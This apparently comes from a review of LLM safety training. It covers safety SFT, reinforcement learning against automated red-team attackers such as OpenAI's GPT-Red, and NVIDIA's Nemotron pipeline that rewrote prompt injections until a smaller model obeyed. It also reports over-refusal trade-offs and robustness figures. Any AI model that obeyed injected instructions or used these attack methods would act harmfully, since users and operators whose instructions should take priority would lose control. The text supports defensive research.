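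*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta started with safety SFT, trained a safety reward model, and then used difficult attack prompts in reinforcement learning. The supervised stage gave the model a basic grasp of the safety rules before the later training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same roles for SFT and reinforcement learning in current reasoning models. SFT, which needs complete example responses, gives the model an initial tendency to behave well, and reinforcement learning then strengthens it using only the attack prompts.

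An experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) helps explain why the first habit is needed. The researchers sampled eight responses from Qwen3-4B to each harmful prompt and dropped the prompt if all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe, because the model would have no better response to learn from. As with the LLM-jp-4 filter, a model that almost never refuses would lose most of its prompts, and SFT can prevent this by making safe responses more common. This filter also removes most prompts for a very safe model. If each response independently has a 97% chance of being safe, all eight will be safe about 78% of the time. Old attacks therefore become less useful as the model gets safer, and the developer needs a supply of attacks that still work.

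### GPT-Red and the training of GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-Red to produce red-team attacks, mainly prompt injections, in which text in a message, web page or file is meant to make a model disobey instructions that should take priority. GPT-Red trained alongside a varied group of defender models. It earned a reward for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new methods. The training took about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs.

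Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors in reinforcement learning for its production models since GPT-5.2. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), gives GPT-5.3 as the starting point.

Requiring defenders to finish the original task discourages over-refusal, because a model that stops work whenever it sees something suspicious doesn't earn the full reward. For jailbreaks, the defender instead learns to lower a score that measures how close its response comes to the most harmful answer possible. A refusal always scores low, so other parts of the training have to keep the model helpful.

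In a controlled experiment, OpenAI trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could try out its attacks first, and one that learned during training. The learning attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on held-out tests. This is good evidence that the source of the attacks matters. But all three runs used reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether SFT or DPO on the same attacks would have worked as well.

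For GPT-5.6, OpenAI trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. It also kept some datasets and all agentic coding out of training to use as tests. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and up to 89%. In a separate automated exercise, fewer than 4% of indirect attacks (those hidden in outside material) succeeded. The model also resisted every attack in a set that people had written for a public competition.

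On one difficult class of direct attacks, the share resisted rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for the newer model. GPT-5.1 had received robustness training, but without attacks from a strong automated attacker. The two models also differ in many other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement. OpenAI also reports one-sixth as many failures on its hardest direct-injection test as its best production model had four months earlier, and a failure rate of 0.05% on GPT-Red's own direct attacks. The 0.05% figure is less informative than the held-out tests because GPT-Red also supplied attacks for the training.

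OpenAI also tested for over-refusal and found normal capabilities unaffected, but its announcement gives no refusal rates. The larger limitation for red-team dialogues is that GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks that seek harmful content, and the phishing dialogue is an example of both.

### Open-weight models in 2026

NVIDIA still includes safety SFT in the training of its open-weight Nemotron models. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it combined prompts from public safety and red-team collections with new ones, including some designed to provoke over-refusal. Classifiers helped choose a suitable kind of response for each prompt, such as offering helpline information, refusing with a brief explanation, or answering the harmless part of a request and ignoring the rest. NVIDIA then generated a short piece of reasoning about safety and a response based on it, and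 removed any response that a moderation classifier flagged. This process doesn't require the model to have failed on the prompts.

NVIDIA also changed how it averaged the SFT loss, which affects how much a refusal counts. It first averaged over all the response tokens in a batch, then switched to averaging within each conversation before averaging across conversations. In a batch with a 30-token refusal and a 2,970-token solution to a programming problem, the refusal has 1% of the weight under the token average and 50% under the conversation average. The proportion of refusals in a dataset can therefore be a poor guide to their influence on training. NVIDIA made the switch because the model had become worse at giving short answers to long inputs, not for safety.

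Safety examples can make up a very small proportion of SFT data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used about 4,000 of them, alongside 822,000 tool-use conversations. NVIDIA doesn't report results with more or fewer safety examples.

For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA included safety in reinforcement learning and then trained more than ten specialised teacher models. The main model learned from the teachers' token probabilities, much as in self-distillation. One teacher specialised in resisting prompt injection. To make its training data, NVIDIA had an attacking model rewrite each attack until Nemotron 3 Nano obeyed it, and kept only the attacks that worked. Some of these may have been easy for the much larger Ultra to resist.

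To decide whether the teacher had resisted, a simple program checked for the specific action the attacker wanted. This avoids many of the labelling errors that people and automatic judges make, but it works only when the harm is an action a program can recognise. No comparable check exists for a phishing email, which may differ from a legitimate notice only in its purpose.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) mostly reused Ultra's safety data for SFT. It added examples about demographic bias and about information that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The Super model then went through reinforcement learning and training with teacher models, with no DPO stage. NVIDIA doesn't explain why it didn't use DPO, so the omission isn't evidence that DPO had failed.

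Other teams still use preference pairs. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a multilingual safety method, runs SFT and then DPO on the model's own responses. The LLM-jp-4 and Index developers also used preference pairs, but Menezes and colleagues settled on safety SFT alone.

### What OpenAI discloses about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's safety tests at length but its training only briefly. The training section mentions reinforcement learning but not safety SFT or DPO pairs. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many red-team dialogues it used, who labelled them or what share of the training they made up.

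The company says it continued the GPT-Red approach. The share of indirect prompt injections that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This difference matters most against an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, a model with the lower rate would have about a 2% chance of resisting 100 in a row, and a model with the higher rate would have about an 81% chance.

OpenAI also tested jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that supplied no training data, which makes this a better test than reusing known attacks. Astra also did better than earlier models against multi-turn attackers quite different from those used in training. This is more relevant to red-team dialogues than the prompt injection results, but it still compares finished models that differ in many ways.

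In a separate account of Astra's development, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits "new training techniques" but doesn't name them, so other developers can't tell whether to copy the attack prompts, the scoring rule or the training method.
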